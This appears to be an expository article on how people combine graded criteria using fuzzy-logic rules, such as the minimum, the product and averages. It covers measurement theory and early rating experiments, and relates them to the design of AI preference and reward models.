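# How people combine graded criteria, and what preference models should assume

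## Degrees, criteria and the rules that combine them

People often judge a thing on several criteria at once, and most things meet each criterion only partly. A bank officer may consider a borrower who is solvent but careless with deadlines, and someone comparing two chatbot answers may find one of them mostly correct but badly written. The officer still has to lend or refuse, and the reader still has to pick an answer, so each must combine the partial scores into one verdict. A *combination rule* is a function that takes a number for each criterion and returns one overall number. Mathematicians have defined many such rules, and since the 1970s researchers have run experiments to find out which of them, if any, match human judgement. The answer now matters to AI developers because they train models to predict which outputs people will prefer, and any such model combines criteria in some way.

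Suppose two answers to the same question are each scored from 0 to 1 on accuracy and clarity. Answer X is nearly all correct but hard to follow, so it gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity. Answer Y gets 0.55 on both. These scores alone don't determine which answer is better overall, because some reasonable rules for combining them rank X first and others rank Y first.

### What a degree is

The mathematics of partial scores goes back to *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965), which deals with classes that lack sharp edges. Dogs clearly belong to the class of animals and rocks clearly don't, but Zadeh considered starfish and bacteria ambiguous. A fuzzy set gives each object a grade of membership from 0 to 1. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a grade of 0.2 for 10 and 0.95 for 100, and he called such an assignment precise, though subjective. A *degree*, in this sense, is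 a number from 0 to 1 for how far something meets a criterion or fits a description.

A degree is easy to confuse with a probability. If X has a clarity degree of 0.3, a judge who has read every word finds it clear to that limited extent, and no further evidence will move the number to 0 or 1. If X had a 0.3 probability of being clear, it would be either clear or unclear, and the judge could find out which by reading it. Zadeh called the notion of a degree "completely nonstatistical in nature" and attributed the imprecision to the lack of sharp criteria for membership rather than to random variables.

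The confusion persists partly because the same formulas appear in both subjects. If two events have probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the probability that both happen is between 0.2 and 0.3, and it is 0.27 if they are independent. Three of the fuzzy rules below return these same three numbers for X. But the independence that justifies multiplying probabilities gives no reason to multiply degrees, so the claim that people multiply them is a hypothesis about how people combine criteria.

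Critics' main complaint about degrees, as Douven (2021) recounts in *Fuzzy Concept Combination*, is that nobody has explained what it means to belong to a set to some intermediate degree. The complaint has some force, since the 0.3 for X is a stipulation and an experimenter would have to estimate it from people's ratings. But Douven also points out that Zadeh meant the theory to apply to real-world phenomena from the start, which makes it testable. If Bob is nice to degree $x$ and an athlete to degree $y$, Zadeh's definition predicts that people will call him a nice athlete to degree $\min(x, y)$.

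### Rules for "and"

Someone who wants an answer that is accurate *and* clear is, in Zadeh's terms, asking for membership in the intersection of two fuzzy sets. He defined that membership as the lower of the two degrees:

$$\min(x, y).$$

This is the *minimum rule*. He argued for it on the grounds that it gives the largest fuzzy set contained in both of the originals. He also compared the two degrees to the mesh sizes of two sieves in series, which together work as a single sieve with the finer mesh. Under this rule X gets 0.30 and Y gets 0.55, so Y ranks well above X.

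The same 1965 paper contains a second candidate, the *product rule* $xy$, which Zadeh listed as a separate algebraic operation. It gives X 0.27 and Y 0.30 (0.3025 before rounding), so Y still wins, though barely. A third candidate is the *Łukasiewicz rule*,

$$\max(0,\; x + y - 1),$$

which adds up the two shortfalls from perfection and subtracts them from 1. X falls short by 0.1 and 0.7, leaving 0.20. Y falls short by 0.45 twice, leaving 0.10. Now X wins.

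There are several versions of "and" for combining degrees, although classical logic has only one. *Fuzzy Set Theory—and Its Applications* (Zimmermann, 2001) explains that many of these operators give the same results when every degree is 0 or 1, and give different results only for degrees in between, so classical logic can't be used to choose among them.

What the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz rule have in common is that all of them are *t-norms* (short for triangular norms). Klement, Mesiar and Pap (2004), in *Triangular norms. Position paper I*, define a t-norm $T$ by four conditions:

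- $T(x, y) = T(y, x)$, so the order of the criteria is irrelevant;
- $T(x, T(y, z)) = T(T(x, y), z)$, so the grouping is irrelevant too;
- raising a degree never lowers the result;
- $T(x, 1) = x$, so a perfectly met criterion drops out.

These conditions imply that no t-norm exceeds the minimum. The product is never greater than the minimum, and the Łukasiewicz rule is never greater than the product. The smallest t-norm is the drastic product, which returns 0 unless at least one criterion is perfectly met.

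### Averages, and a rule between "and" and "or"

Most people who have to combine marks would probably reach for an average. The *weighted average* is

$$wx + (1-w)y,$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. With equal weights X gets 0.60 and Y gets 0.55, so X wins. Zadeh's paper already includes this rule as well, under the name of convex combination, in a form general enough to let the weight differ from object to object.

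The ordinary average belongs to a family called *power means*:

$$\left(\frac{x^p + y^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The method is to transform each degree, average the transformed values, and undo the transformation. *Aggregation functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues, 2011) gives the general version, in which any continuous, strictly monotone function can replace the power. At $p = 1$ the result is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean $\sqrt{xy}$ as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ approaches minus infinity. X scores higher than Y when $p$ is above about 0.38, and lower when $p$ is below it.

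The last rule has had a large part in the experimental work. Zysno and Zimmermann (1980), in *Latent connectives in human decision making*, wanted a rule that could sit anywhere between "and" and "or". For "and" they took the product. For "or" they took its dual, $x + y - xy$, which comes from multiplying the two shortfalls and subtracting the result from 1. The *Zimmermann–Zysno operator* blends the two with a parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

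$$(xy)^{1-\gamma}\,(x + y - xy)^{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the formula gives the product, and at $\gamma = 1$ it gives the dual. As $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1, X's score rises from 0.27 to 0.93 and Y's from 0.30 to 0.80. The scores are equal, at about 0.46, near $\gamma = 0.43$. A judge with a $\gamma$ of 0.3 therefore prefers Y, and one with a $\gamma$ of 0.6 prefers X, although both use the same formula.

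Grabisch and colleagues class the operator as a "mixed" function because its output can fall below the lowest input or rise above the highest, as it does for X at the two ends. It is associative only at $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. At other values, with three criteria, combining the first two and then including the third can give a different answer from combining the last two first, so the formula has to be applied to all the criteria at once.

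| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Equal degrees come back unchanged | A zero on one criterion forces a zero overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min(x,y)$ | 0.30 | **0.55** | yes | yes |
| Product | $xy$ | 0.27 | **0.30** | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, x+y-1)$ | **0.20** | 0.10 | no | yes |
| Geometric mean | $\sqrt{xy}$ | 0.52 | **0.55** | yes | yes |
| Zimmermann–Zysno, $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\sqrt{xy(x+y-xy)}$ | **0.50** | 0.49 | no | yes |
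| Average | $(x+y)/2$ | **0.60** | 0.55 | yes | no |
| Maximum | $\max(x,y)$ | **0.90** | 0.55 | yes | no |

### How the rules differ in behaviour

**Compensation** means that a high degree on one criterion makes up for a low degree on another. Writers use the word in two ways, sometimes within one book. Zimmermann calls a rule compensatory if a change in one degree can offset a change in the other and leave the overall score unchanged. The product passes this test, because X could drop from 0.9 to 0.6 on accuracy, rise from 0.3 to 0.45 on clarity, and still score 0.27. The minimum fails it, because no gain in accuracy can make up for a loss in X's clarity. Yet Zimmermann's classification of operators lists all t-norms, including the product, as "noncompensatory".

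The second usage makes sense if compensation means raising the verdict above the weakest degree. No t-norm can do this, but the average usually does. X's clarity is 0.3, and its average is 0.6. It seems best to keep in mind that the product permits trade-offs but never gives a verdict above the weakest degree.

**Weights** make some criteria count for more than others. Under the weighted average, X beats Y whenever accuracy has more than 5/12 of the weight, or about 0.42. Grabisch and colleagues describe how to put whole-number weights into any symmetric rule by entering the more important criterion several times. For the product, this amounts to raising its degree to a power. If accuracy counts double, X scores $0.9^2 \times 0.3 = 0.243$ against Y's 0.166, so the product now favors X instead of Y. Repeating accuracy doesn't change the minimum, because the lowest of (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) is still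 0.3. A single choice of X therefore doesn't show whether someone averages with equal weights or multiplies and cares more about accuracy.

**Interaction** occurs when the effect of one criterion depends on the level of another. The average has no interaction, since with equal weights an extra 0.1 of clarity adds 0.05 to any answer's score. Under the product, it adds 0.09 to X but only 0.055 to Y, because X is more accurate. Under the minimum, it adds the full 0.1 to X and nothing to Y, whose score is then limited by its accuracy. Interaction also depends on the scale of the verdict. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the two criteria contribute separately to $\log(xy)$. An *additive model* transforms each criterion on its own and sums the results. The product rule is therefore equivalent to an additive model for ranking options with no zero scores.

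A **cut-off** is a level on one criterion below which a judge rejects an option whatever its other merits. The minimum and the product have a cut-off only at zero, and the average has none. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, the cut-off on one criterion depends on the score on the other. An answer with accuracy 0.9 gets an overall zero if its clarity is 0.1 or lower, while an answer with accuracy 0.55 gets one if its clarity is 0.45 or lower. A judge can also add a fixed cut-off to any rule. For example, a judge who discards anything below 0.4 on clarity and then averages eliminates X, which plain averaging puts first.

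**Idempotence** means that equal inputs return the same value, so an answer that scores 0.55 on every criterion gets 0.55 overall. Every power mean is idempotent. Klement and colleagues note that the minimum is the only t-norm that is idempotent over the whole range from 0 to 1. The Zimmermann–Zysno operator returns 0.55 for Y when $\gamma$ is about 0.62, but with the same $\gamma$ it does not return 0.9 for an answer that scores 0.9 on both criteria.

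The choice of rule usually matters little with two criteria, but it can matter a lot with ten. An answer that scores 0.9 on each of ten criteria gets 0.9 under the minimum or the average, 0.35 under the product, and 0 under the Łukasiewicz rule, because its ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1. Zimmermann observes that a product normally falls with each further set multiplied in, which may or may not be what the user wants. When text is scored against long lists of criteria, product scores from lists of different lengths therefore aren't comparable.

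### Andness

It would be convenient to have one number for how strict a rule is. Jozo Dujmović, a computer scientist, introduced such a measure in 1974 and called it *andness*. Bai, Dujmović and Wang (2025), in *BACON*, restate the general formula for $n$ criteria, as part of a decision system whose logic they present as a model of human reasoning. For two criteria it comes down to

$$\text{andness} = 2 - 3 \times (\text{average value of the rule over the unit square}).$$

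The unit square is the set of all pairs $(x, y)$ with both degrees between 0 and 1, and each pair counts equally. Of two numbers drawn at random from that range, the higher averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3. The constants 2 and 3 give the maximum a value of $2 - 3 \times 2/3 = 0$ and the minimum a value of $2 - 3 \times 1/3 = 1$. The arithmetic mean averages 1/2, which gives 0.5, halfway between the two. The product averages 1/4, which gives 1.25.

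The product's andness is above 1 because the product is stricter than the minimum. *Andness Directedness for t-Norms and t-Conorms* (2022) gives the full range for two criteria as −1 to 2, with the drastic product at 2. The Łukasiewicz rule averages 1/6 over the unit square, so its andness is 1.5.

That last figure shows how misleading andness can be, since a stricter rule need not favour the balanced answer. The minimum (1) and the product (1.25) favour Y, but the Łukasiewicz rule, which is stricter than either, favours X. Wherever the two degrees sum to more than 1, this rule depends only on their sum, so it ranks such answers exactly as the average does. Its andness is high because its scores are low. They never exceed the product's, and they are zero wherever the two degrees sum to 1 or less. But a rule can give both X and Y low scores without ranking the balanced answer higher. The 2022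 paper found something similar when it tuned five families of t-norms to the same andness of 1.6. For an option scoring 0.5 on both criteria, two of the families returned zero and the others returned more than 0.1. Andness is an average over all possible inputs, so it may not describe how a rule treats the particular options a judge faces.

### From scores to choices

A combination rule gives each answer a score. People, however, often report only which of two answers they prefer, and they don't always pick the same one when asked again. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects scores with such choices. If the answers have scores $s_X$ and $s_Y$, the probability that a person prefers X is

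$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_X - s_Y)}}.$$

Equal scores give X an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives it about a 73% chance. The scores can be any real numbers, and the probability depends only on the difference between them, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. This probability describes how often people choose X, so it too differs from a degree, which describes how good X is on a criterion.

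Developers train a *reward model* on human or AI judgements to score outputs, then use its scores to guide the training of another model, typically a chatbot. In the classic set-up, the judgements are choices between pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit those choices as well as possible. The formula contains one overall score per answer and no term for accuracy or clarity. If most people prefer Y to X, the fitted score for Y must be higher, and a reward model could produce that result by approximating the minimum, the product, or an average that gives clarity more weight.

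## What ratings and choices can reveal about the rule

Several rules can explain a preference for answer Y (0.55 on both accuracy and clarity) over answer X (0.9 on accuracy, 0.3 on clarity). Even if a person compared every possible pair of answers and made no mistakes, an experimenter couldn't tell some of these rules apart without learning the degrees of accuracy and clarity from a source other than the choices.

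### Products and power means rank like sums

Taking logarithms turns a product of positive degrees into a sum and keeps the order of the options. The sum is −1.31 for X and −1.20 for Y, so Y still ranks higher. Conversely, the exponential of any additive score is a multiplicative score with the same ranking, as Bouyssou and Pirlot point out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measurement for decisions on multiple criteria. In a physical example from Luce (1965), one can order moving bodies by kinetic energy using either a sum or a product of a function of mass and a function of velocity.

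A power mean with any finite exponent also ranks options exactly as some additive model does. For a positive exponent $p$, halving the sum and taking the $p$-th root don't affect the order, so the power mean ranks options by $x^p + y^p$. For a negative $p$, the root reverses the order, so the sum to rank by is $-x^p - y^p$. At $p = -1$, this sum is −4.44 for X and −3.64 for Y. In the limit $p \to 0$, the power mean is the geometric mean, which ranks options by $\log x + \log y$.

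Suppose Ann multiplies her degrees while Ben averages his. Where Ann's degree is $d$, Ben's is $1 + \log_{10} d$. He therefore gives X 0.95 and 0.48, and gives Y 0.74 on both criteria. His averages are 0.72 for X and 0.74 for Y, so he picks Y, as Ann does. They will agree on every pair of answers for which Ann's degrees are at least 0.1. An experimenter who has the answers and the choices, but not the degrees, can't tell which of them multiplies.

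An additive model can thus fit a person's choices perfectly even if the person never adds anything. Bouyssou and Pirlot make this point when they defend the model against the charge of being arbitrary, explaining that the analyst picks the function for each criterion so that additivity holds. But if the experimenter already knows that Ann's degrees for X are 0.9 and 0.3, the functions can't be adjusted to fit her choices, and her choice of Y is evidence against an equally weighted average.

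### The flat regions of the minimum rule

The minimum is the limit of the power means as $p$ goes to minus infinity, and the equivalence doesn't hold there. If an answer's clarity is 0.3, raising its accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the minimum at 0.3. If its clarity is 0.9, the same improvement raises the minimum from 0.5 to 0.8. In an additive model the improvement adds the same amount in both cases, so it can't raise the score in one and leave it unchanged in the other.

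Under the minimum rule, improving a criterion has no effect unless it is the lowest. If several tie for lowest, they must all rise. With clarity at 0.3, all accuracies from 0.3 to 1 tie, but the judge never prefers less accuracy, whatever the clarity. Bouyssou and Pirlot call such preferences "weakly separable", meaning that changing the other criteria can turn a preference between two levels of a criterion into a tie but never reverse it. They report that, for a finite or countable set of options, a complete and transitive ranking is weakly separable exactly when some function that never decreases in any criterion represents it. The minimum and the maximum are both such functions.

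These ties are hard to observe because a power mean can come very close to them. Suppose two criteria take only the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A power mean with $p = -7$ then reproduces every strict preference of the minimum rule, differing from it only on ties. This is because the power mean is at most $2^{1/7}$, or about 1.10, times the minimum, while two different minima on this scale differ by a factor of at least 10/9, or about 1.11. Raising X's accuracy from 0.9 to 1 leaves its minimum unchanged and raises its power mean by about 0.00001, which no experiment on people could detect.

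An additive model can therefore imitate the minimum rule, but only with an unusually steep transformation. With $p = -7$, an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 counts 127 times as much as one from 0.2 to 1. If the experimenter has fixed the degrees separately, this steepness shows that the judge cares almost entirely about the weakest criterion, whether or not the remaining ties are exact.

### Nested rules and preferential independence

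A judge may also use one rule within a group of criteria and another across groups. Suppose a reader values clarity and brevity only to the extent that an answer is accurate, and scores answers by

$$\text{accuracy} \times (\text{clarity} + \text{brevity}).$$

Suppose answer A has accuracy 0.8 and clarity 0.2, and answer B has accuracy 0.5 and clarity 0.6. If both have brevity 0.1, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.35. If both have brevity 0.9, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.75. The preference flips even though the two answers are equally brief in each case. No additive model can produce this reversal, because equal brevity would add the same amount to both scores.

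A score that includes a minimum can also reverse the ranking of two answers when their shared level of clarity changes. Under the score min(accuracy, clarity) + brevity, an answer with accuracy 0.9 and brevity 0.2 beats one with accuracy 0.3 and brevity 0.5 by 1.1 to 0.8 if both have clarity 0.9. If both have clarity 0.2, the more accurate answer loses 0.4 to 0.7. With a minimum over all three criteria, changing the shared clarity could produce a tie but not a reversal.

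These nested rules violate *preferential independence*, a formal condition that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made standard in decision analysis with their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest if preferences between options that share the same levels on the rest don't depend on what those levels are. Criteria are *mutually* preferentially independent if this holds for every group. In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) restate the central result that, with three or more criteria, mutual preferential independence is necessary for an additive value function and, given some technical conditions, sufficient.

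Checking one criterion at a time can miss a violation. In the accuracy × (clarity + brevity) example, more of each criterion is always better as long as the degrees are positive, so every single-criterion check passes. The violation appears only when the experimenter has people trade accuracy against clarity and then changes the brevity that both answers share.

Preferences can fail even the simpler check. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, and people who like pizza better than steak but don't want pizza two days running. They add that many decision analysts blame such failures on badly chosen criteria and would make variety a criterion. That may be good advice for building a decision aid, but it is risky in an experiment on combination rules, because an experimenter who can redefine the criteria after seeing the data can often fit a sum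 to preferences that ruled one out under the original criteria.

### Conjoint measurement

Preferential independence is part of *conjoint measurement*, a theory that Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached similar results in 1960, and David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky gave the full mathematical treatment in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Physicists can measure length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end. Criteria such as clarity can't be measured this way, so Luce and Tukey asked whether trade-offs between criteria could provide a scale instead.

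Bouyssou and Pirlot use the example of a consultant choosing an office to show how an analyst can build scales of value without ratings, by asking only which offices would be equally good. For the consultant, a rise from 70% to 78% in the share of clients living nearby would make up for a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20. Starting from 78%, the share would have to rise to 88% to make up for the same five minutes, so the two rises are equal in value. By repeating the question, the analyst can mark off a scale for nearby clients in equal steps of value, then use one of those steps to mark off a scale for commuting.

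The scales are unique up to a common unit and a free choice of zero on each criterion. They don't show which rule people use, because the procedure builds them on the assumption that values add. For a person who multiplies, it recovers the logarithms of the degrees. It can test only whether *any* additive scales exist.

With at least three criteria that matter, the main requirement is independence, alongside complete and transitive preferences and levels fine enough to allow exact matches. With two criteria, preferences must also satisfy the *Thomsen condition*. Write $(a_1, c_1)$ for an answer with accuracy $a_1$ and clarity $c_1$, and $\sim$ for "equally good". The condition is that

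$$(a_1, c_1) \sim (a_2, c_2) \;\text{ and }\; (a_2, c_3) \sim (a_3, c_1) \;\text{ imply }\; (a_1, c_3) \sim (a_3, c_2).$$

Any additive score satisfies it, which follows from adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides. So do the product and the power means. The Zimmermann–Zysno operator, which ranges between "and" and "or", violates it whenever $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so one could in principle detect this rule from perfect choices without knowing the degrees. But the violations can be tiny. At $\gamma = 0.5$, accuracies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 and clarities of 0.8, 0.486 and 0.652 make the two premises true (to rounding), and the two answers that should then tie differ by only about 0.001.

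Real experiments cover only a limited number of options, and exact matches among them are rare, so independence no longer guarantees that a sum can represent the preferences. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options, with three levels on each of two criteria, that satisfies independence but that no sum can represent. They describe a practical alternative in which each observed preference becomes an inequality between sums of unknown values, and a computer checks whether all the inequalities can hold together. If they can, there are usually infinitely many solutions, so the preferences don't determine the exact shape of the transformations.

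People's mistakes make the rule harder to identify. A single inconsistent answer can violate an axiom, and an error early in a chain of matches carries over into the later ones. The alternative is to fit several formulas and keep the one that comes closest, which tolerates error but may favor a formula because it is flexible. Corstjens and Gautschi (1983), in *Conjoint Analysis*, applied both methods to individuals' preferences over three factors to decide between $x + y + z$ and the nested rule $x(y + z)$. The axiom tests and the fitted models gave a number of conflicting diagnoses, so a study's conclusion about the rule may depend partly on its method of analysis.

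### What ratings add

A rating contains information about distances as well as order. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a doctor who rates five cities as places to work: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. By these ratings, replacing Boston with San Francisco would be a bigger improvement than replacing Ann Arbor with Chicago. Any increasing transformation of the ratings keeps the order of the cities, but in general only a linear one also keeps the order of the improvements.

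If ratings have this meaning, the product and its logarithm are no longer interchangeable. Raising clarity from 0.3 to 0.4 adds more to the product when accuracy is high, but it adds 0.29 to the logarithm whatever the accuracy. Whether ratings have this meaning is disputed. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that, if asked to compare two improvements, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". No choice between options corresponds directly to the answer to such a question.

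Mixing ratings and choices carelessly can also produce a wrong model. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so an additive model can represent the person's choices perfectly. If asked for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally say 0.6. But the correct midpoint for the additive model is about 0.45, because the person would give up 40 out of 50 years to raise quality from 0.2 to 0.45, and would give up the same 40 to raise it from 0.45 to 1. An analyst who collects the natural answers for each criterion and adds them up will misrank some lives. The same error occurs with X and Y if the judge multiplies. The separate ratings add up to 1.2 for X and 1.1 for Y, although the judge prefers Y.

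Noisy choices carry some information about distances too, because Bradley–Terry probabilities depend on how far apart two scores are. Suppose the accuracy of both X and Y is cut in half. If a person's score is the logarithm of the product, the difference stays the same and so does the probability of choosing Y. If the score is the product itself, the difference halves and the choices move closer to fifty-fifty. This is a usable test, but it rests on the logistic formula and on people being equally erratic about good and bad answers. (A sum of transformed features inside a formula of this general type also follows from axioms that Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose.)

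Ratings have a further complication, which the psychologist Norman Anderson built into his theory of how people integrate information. A person first assigns a value to each criterion, then combines the values and turns the result into a mark on the scale, which is all the experimenter sees. If a judge multiplies the values but reports the square root of the result, X gets 0.52, which is its geometric mean.

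Many raters also avoid the ends of a scale, a habit called *central tendency*. If a judge uses the minimum rule but reports $0.2 + 0.6 \times \text{verdict}$, an answer with accuracy 0.9 and clarity 0 gets 0.2 instead of 0. An experimenter who takes the rating at face value will conclude that accuracy partly made up for the lack of clarity, even though the judge gave no credit for accuracy.

It helps to have people rate each criterion and the overall verdict on the same scale, since part of the distortion then cancels. If a judge distorts all ratings by the same increasing function and follows the minimum rule, the overall rating still equals the lowest criterion rating. The product rule still holds for the distorted ratings only if the distortion is a power function, and the average rule only if it is linear. In this respect, the minimum rule is the easiest of the three to test with ratings.

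The minimum rule requires a common scale across criteria, so that a clarity of 0.3 really is lower than an accuracy of 0.9. An additive model with free transformations doesn't need this, because the function for clarity can absorb any recalibration of its scores. Bouyssou and Pirlot raise the issue for fuzzy integrals, a family of rules that includes the minimum. They call this assumption a "commensurability hypothesis" and consider it much less natural for multiple criteria than for decisions under uncertainty.

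Finally, the degrees depend on how the experimenter measures them. A clarity of 0.3 could be one person's mark on a slider, or the share of people who answer yes when asked whether the text is clear. The relation between these two measures may be curved, and a curve can turn a product into an average, as with Ann and Ben. Shares can also follow the minimum rule merely because people have different thresholds for saying yes.

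### What a discriminating test needs

An experiment can separate the rules only if it measures the degrees independently of the verdicts it is trying to explain. Ideally, the same people judge each criterion on its own, using the scale they will later use for the whole, and the experimenter keeps those numbers fixed when fitting the rule. If the experimenter fits the degrees and the rule together, the degrees are again free to vary, which is what made Ann and Ben look alike.

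The options matter as much as the measurements. If every option is good on all criteria or bad on all of them, nearly any rule will fit. Informative comparisons set an option that is good on one criterion and bad on the other against one that is middling on both. The uneven options should also come in mirror-image pairs, because a single choice of X could reflect a heavy weight on accuracy. Suppose X′ has an accuracy of 0.3 and a clarity of 0.9, and the judge compares both X and X′ with Y. Under a weighted average, at least one of them beats Y whatever the weights, since X wins if accuracy has more than 5/12 of the weight and X′ wins if clarity does. Under a weighted product, X needs accuracy to have more than about 55% of the total exponent, and X′ needs the same for clarity, so at most one can win.

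| Comparison (accuracy, clarity) | Minimum | Product, any positive weights | Average, any positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), each against (0.55, 0.55) | neither beats the middling answer | at most one does | at least one does |
| (0.9, 0.3) against (0.6, 0.3) | tie | the more accurate answer wins | the more accurate answer wins |

If both mirror images beat Y, the judge isn't multiplying, and if neither does, the judge isn't averaging. If exactly one does, the judge weights the criteria unequally, and the experimenter needs options with other degrees. The comparison in the bottom row distinguishes taking the minimum from multiplying, although it takes many repetitions to tell a tie from a slight preference. With three or more criteria, the experimenter should also repeat some comparisons in which both options share the same level of one criterion, first high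 and then low, since preferences that reverse between the two levels suggest a nested rule.

The analysis has to look at individuals as well as group averages. Suppose half the judges use the minimum and half use the maximum. The first half rate X 0.3 and the second half rate it 0.9, so the mean rating is 0.6, the same as under the average rule. The minimum and maximum of two numbers always add up to the sum of the numbers, so the group's mean ratings would fit the average rule exactly for every option, even though none of the judges average.

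Averaging across judges can also make a rule look stricter than it is. If one judge rates an answer 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, and another rates it 0.3 and 0.9, both will give it 0.3 overall under the minimum rule. An experimenter who has only the averages will see 0.6 for each criterion and an overall rating of 0.3, which is lower than the minimum of the averages (0.6) and even their product (0.36).

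## Rating experiments on tiles, borrowers and other evaluations

### Metallic containers

*On the suitability of minimum and product operators* (Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno, 1979) reports an early experiment on these rules. Sixty students at RWTH Aachen, a technical university in Germany, rated 20 objects on how far each was a metallic object, a container and a metallic container. Zimmermann recounts that the students came for two interviews about three days apart, which gave them time to forget their earlier answers. The experimenters wanted two criteria that varied independently and mattered equally, and ran a pretest to check this. The students answered in percentages, but the experimenters used only the order of the answers and converted it into degrees with a standard psychological scaling method.

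Six of the objects show the pattern:

| Object | Metallic object | Container | Metallic container | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 0.55 | 0.80 | **0.67** | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Cash register | 0.69 | 0.40 | **0.54** | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Silver spoon | 0.97 | 0.26 | **0.33** | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Wine barrel | 0.13 | 0.98 | **0.19** | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
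| Pram | 0.28 | 0.45 | **0.24** | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Nail | 1.00 | 0.00 | **0.00** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Over all 20 objects, the rating as a metallic container was on average 0.052 above the minimum and 0.134 above the product. Both differences were statistically significant, so the experimenters rejected both rules, though Zimmermann adds that the minimum is the better of the two. Other t-norms wouldn't have helped. Fifteen of the 20 objects got a combined rating above the lower of their two single ratings, and no t-norm can exceed the minimum. (Zimmermann gives two slightly different values for the shovel and the water bottle, but both objects are above the minimum either way.)

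The students did not average the two ratings either. The average works well for the bathtub and the cash register, but it rates a nail 0.5 as a metallic container, while the students rated it zero. The average is off by about 0.15 per object, the product by 0.13 and the minimum by 0.07. The geometric mean does about as well as the minimum, at 0.06, but it errs in the opposite direction from the minimum, rating the spoon and the barrel too high.

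The case against the minimum is weaker than it looks, because each of the three scales runs from exactly 0 for the lowest object to exactly 1 for the highest. One of the 20 objects, simply called "container", has a degree of 1 as a metallic container but only 0.847 as a metallic object, which is also what the minimum rule predicts for the combination. If the top of the combined scale is too high by that amount, multiplying all the combined degrees by 0.847 corrects it. The mean difference from the minimum then drops from about 0.05 to almost exactly zero, and the typical error from 0.07 to 0.03. The product is still 0.08 too low on average.

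This correction uses a number picked after seeing the data, so it doesn't show that the students took minimums. But Zimmermann says the scaling produces an interval scale, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The minimum rule requires all the ratings to be on a common scale, so the experiment rules it out only if a 1 for "metallic container" means the same as a 1 for "metallic object".

### Tiles and borrowers

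Zimmermann's own explanation was that people compensate. He observed that when managers make decisions, they almost always let a strong point offset a weak one, but rarely completely. He also suggested that people think with "merging connectives" that their language has no word for, so they say "and" or "or", whichever seems closer. If he is right, an experimenter who uses "and" in a question may push people toward a stricter rule than they normally use.

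Zysno and Zimmermann therefore asked for combined ratings without using either word in their 1980 experiment. In one set of ratings, people judged how close tiles came to an ideal tile. Another set used verbal descriptions. Of the compensatory formulas they tried, the one now named after them fitted best.

Zysno and Zimmermann (1983), in *Decisions and evaluations by hierarchical aggregation of information*, then applied the operator to a problem from working life, how bank staff judge whether a person is creditworthy. They drew up a hierarchy of criteria with 18 credit clerks. Eight basic criteria, such as income minus expenses, motivation and economic thinking, fed into broader ones such as security, liquidity and business behavior, and eventually into creditworthiness itself.

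The experimenters invented their applicants because real credit files leave out people the bank turned away at the start, which would have biased the sample. They filled in 120 application forms at random and discarded the 40 least plausible. They then added information from a credit agency and a short record of a conversation with a clerk to each remaining form. Two credit experts helped them choose 50 applicants who covered the combinations of good and bad criteria evenly. They had every applicant request 8,000 marks, because a person may be creditworthy for that amount but not for 15,000.

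For each junction in the hierarchy, the experimenters could compare the observed rating with the rating a formula predicted from those below it. Zimmermann shows the results for security, which depended on unmortgaged real estate and other net property. The weighted geometric mean failed "drastically". The Zimmermann–Zysno operator, with weights for the criteria and its own $\gamma$, did best.

A geometric mean would fit poorly here because a borrower who owns a house outright but has few other assets still offers a bank good security. If the two degrees are 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.09, while the operator with $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal weights returns 0.57. Real estate and other property can largely substitute for each other, which is much less true of being metallic and being a container. The bank study's results may therefore reflect how these two criteria are related more than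 a general human way of combining scores.

The good fit also came partly from the operator's flexibility. Zimmermann acknowledges that he and Zysno estimated $\gamma$ from the same ratings they used to judge the fit. To predict $\gamma$ in advance, they would have needed a theory of how its value at one level of the hierarchy relates to its value at another, and a further experiment to test that theory. Without such a theory, the operator can describe a clerk's ratings after the fact but can't predict how the same clerk would combine a new pair of criteria. Grouping the criteria differently could also have changed the overall scores, because the operator isn't associative.

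The bank staff also had to say yes or no to each applicant. The number of approvals per applicant covered the whole range from 0 to 45. If the staff had all decided in the same way and treated creditworthiness as all or nothing, they would have unanimously approved or refused each applicant. A formula that predicts the ratings well may therefore still predict a particular banker's decisions poorly.

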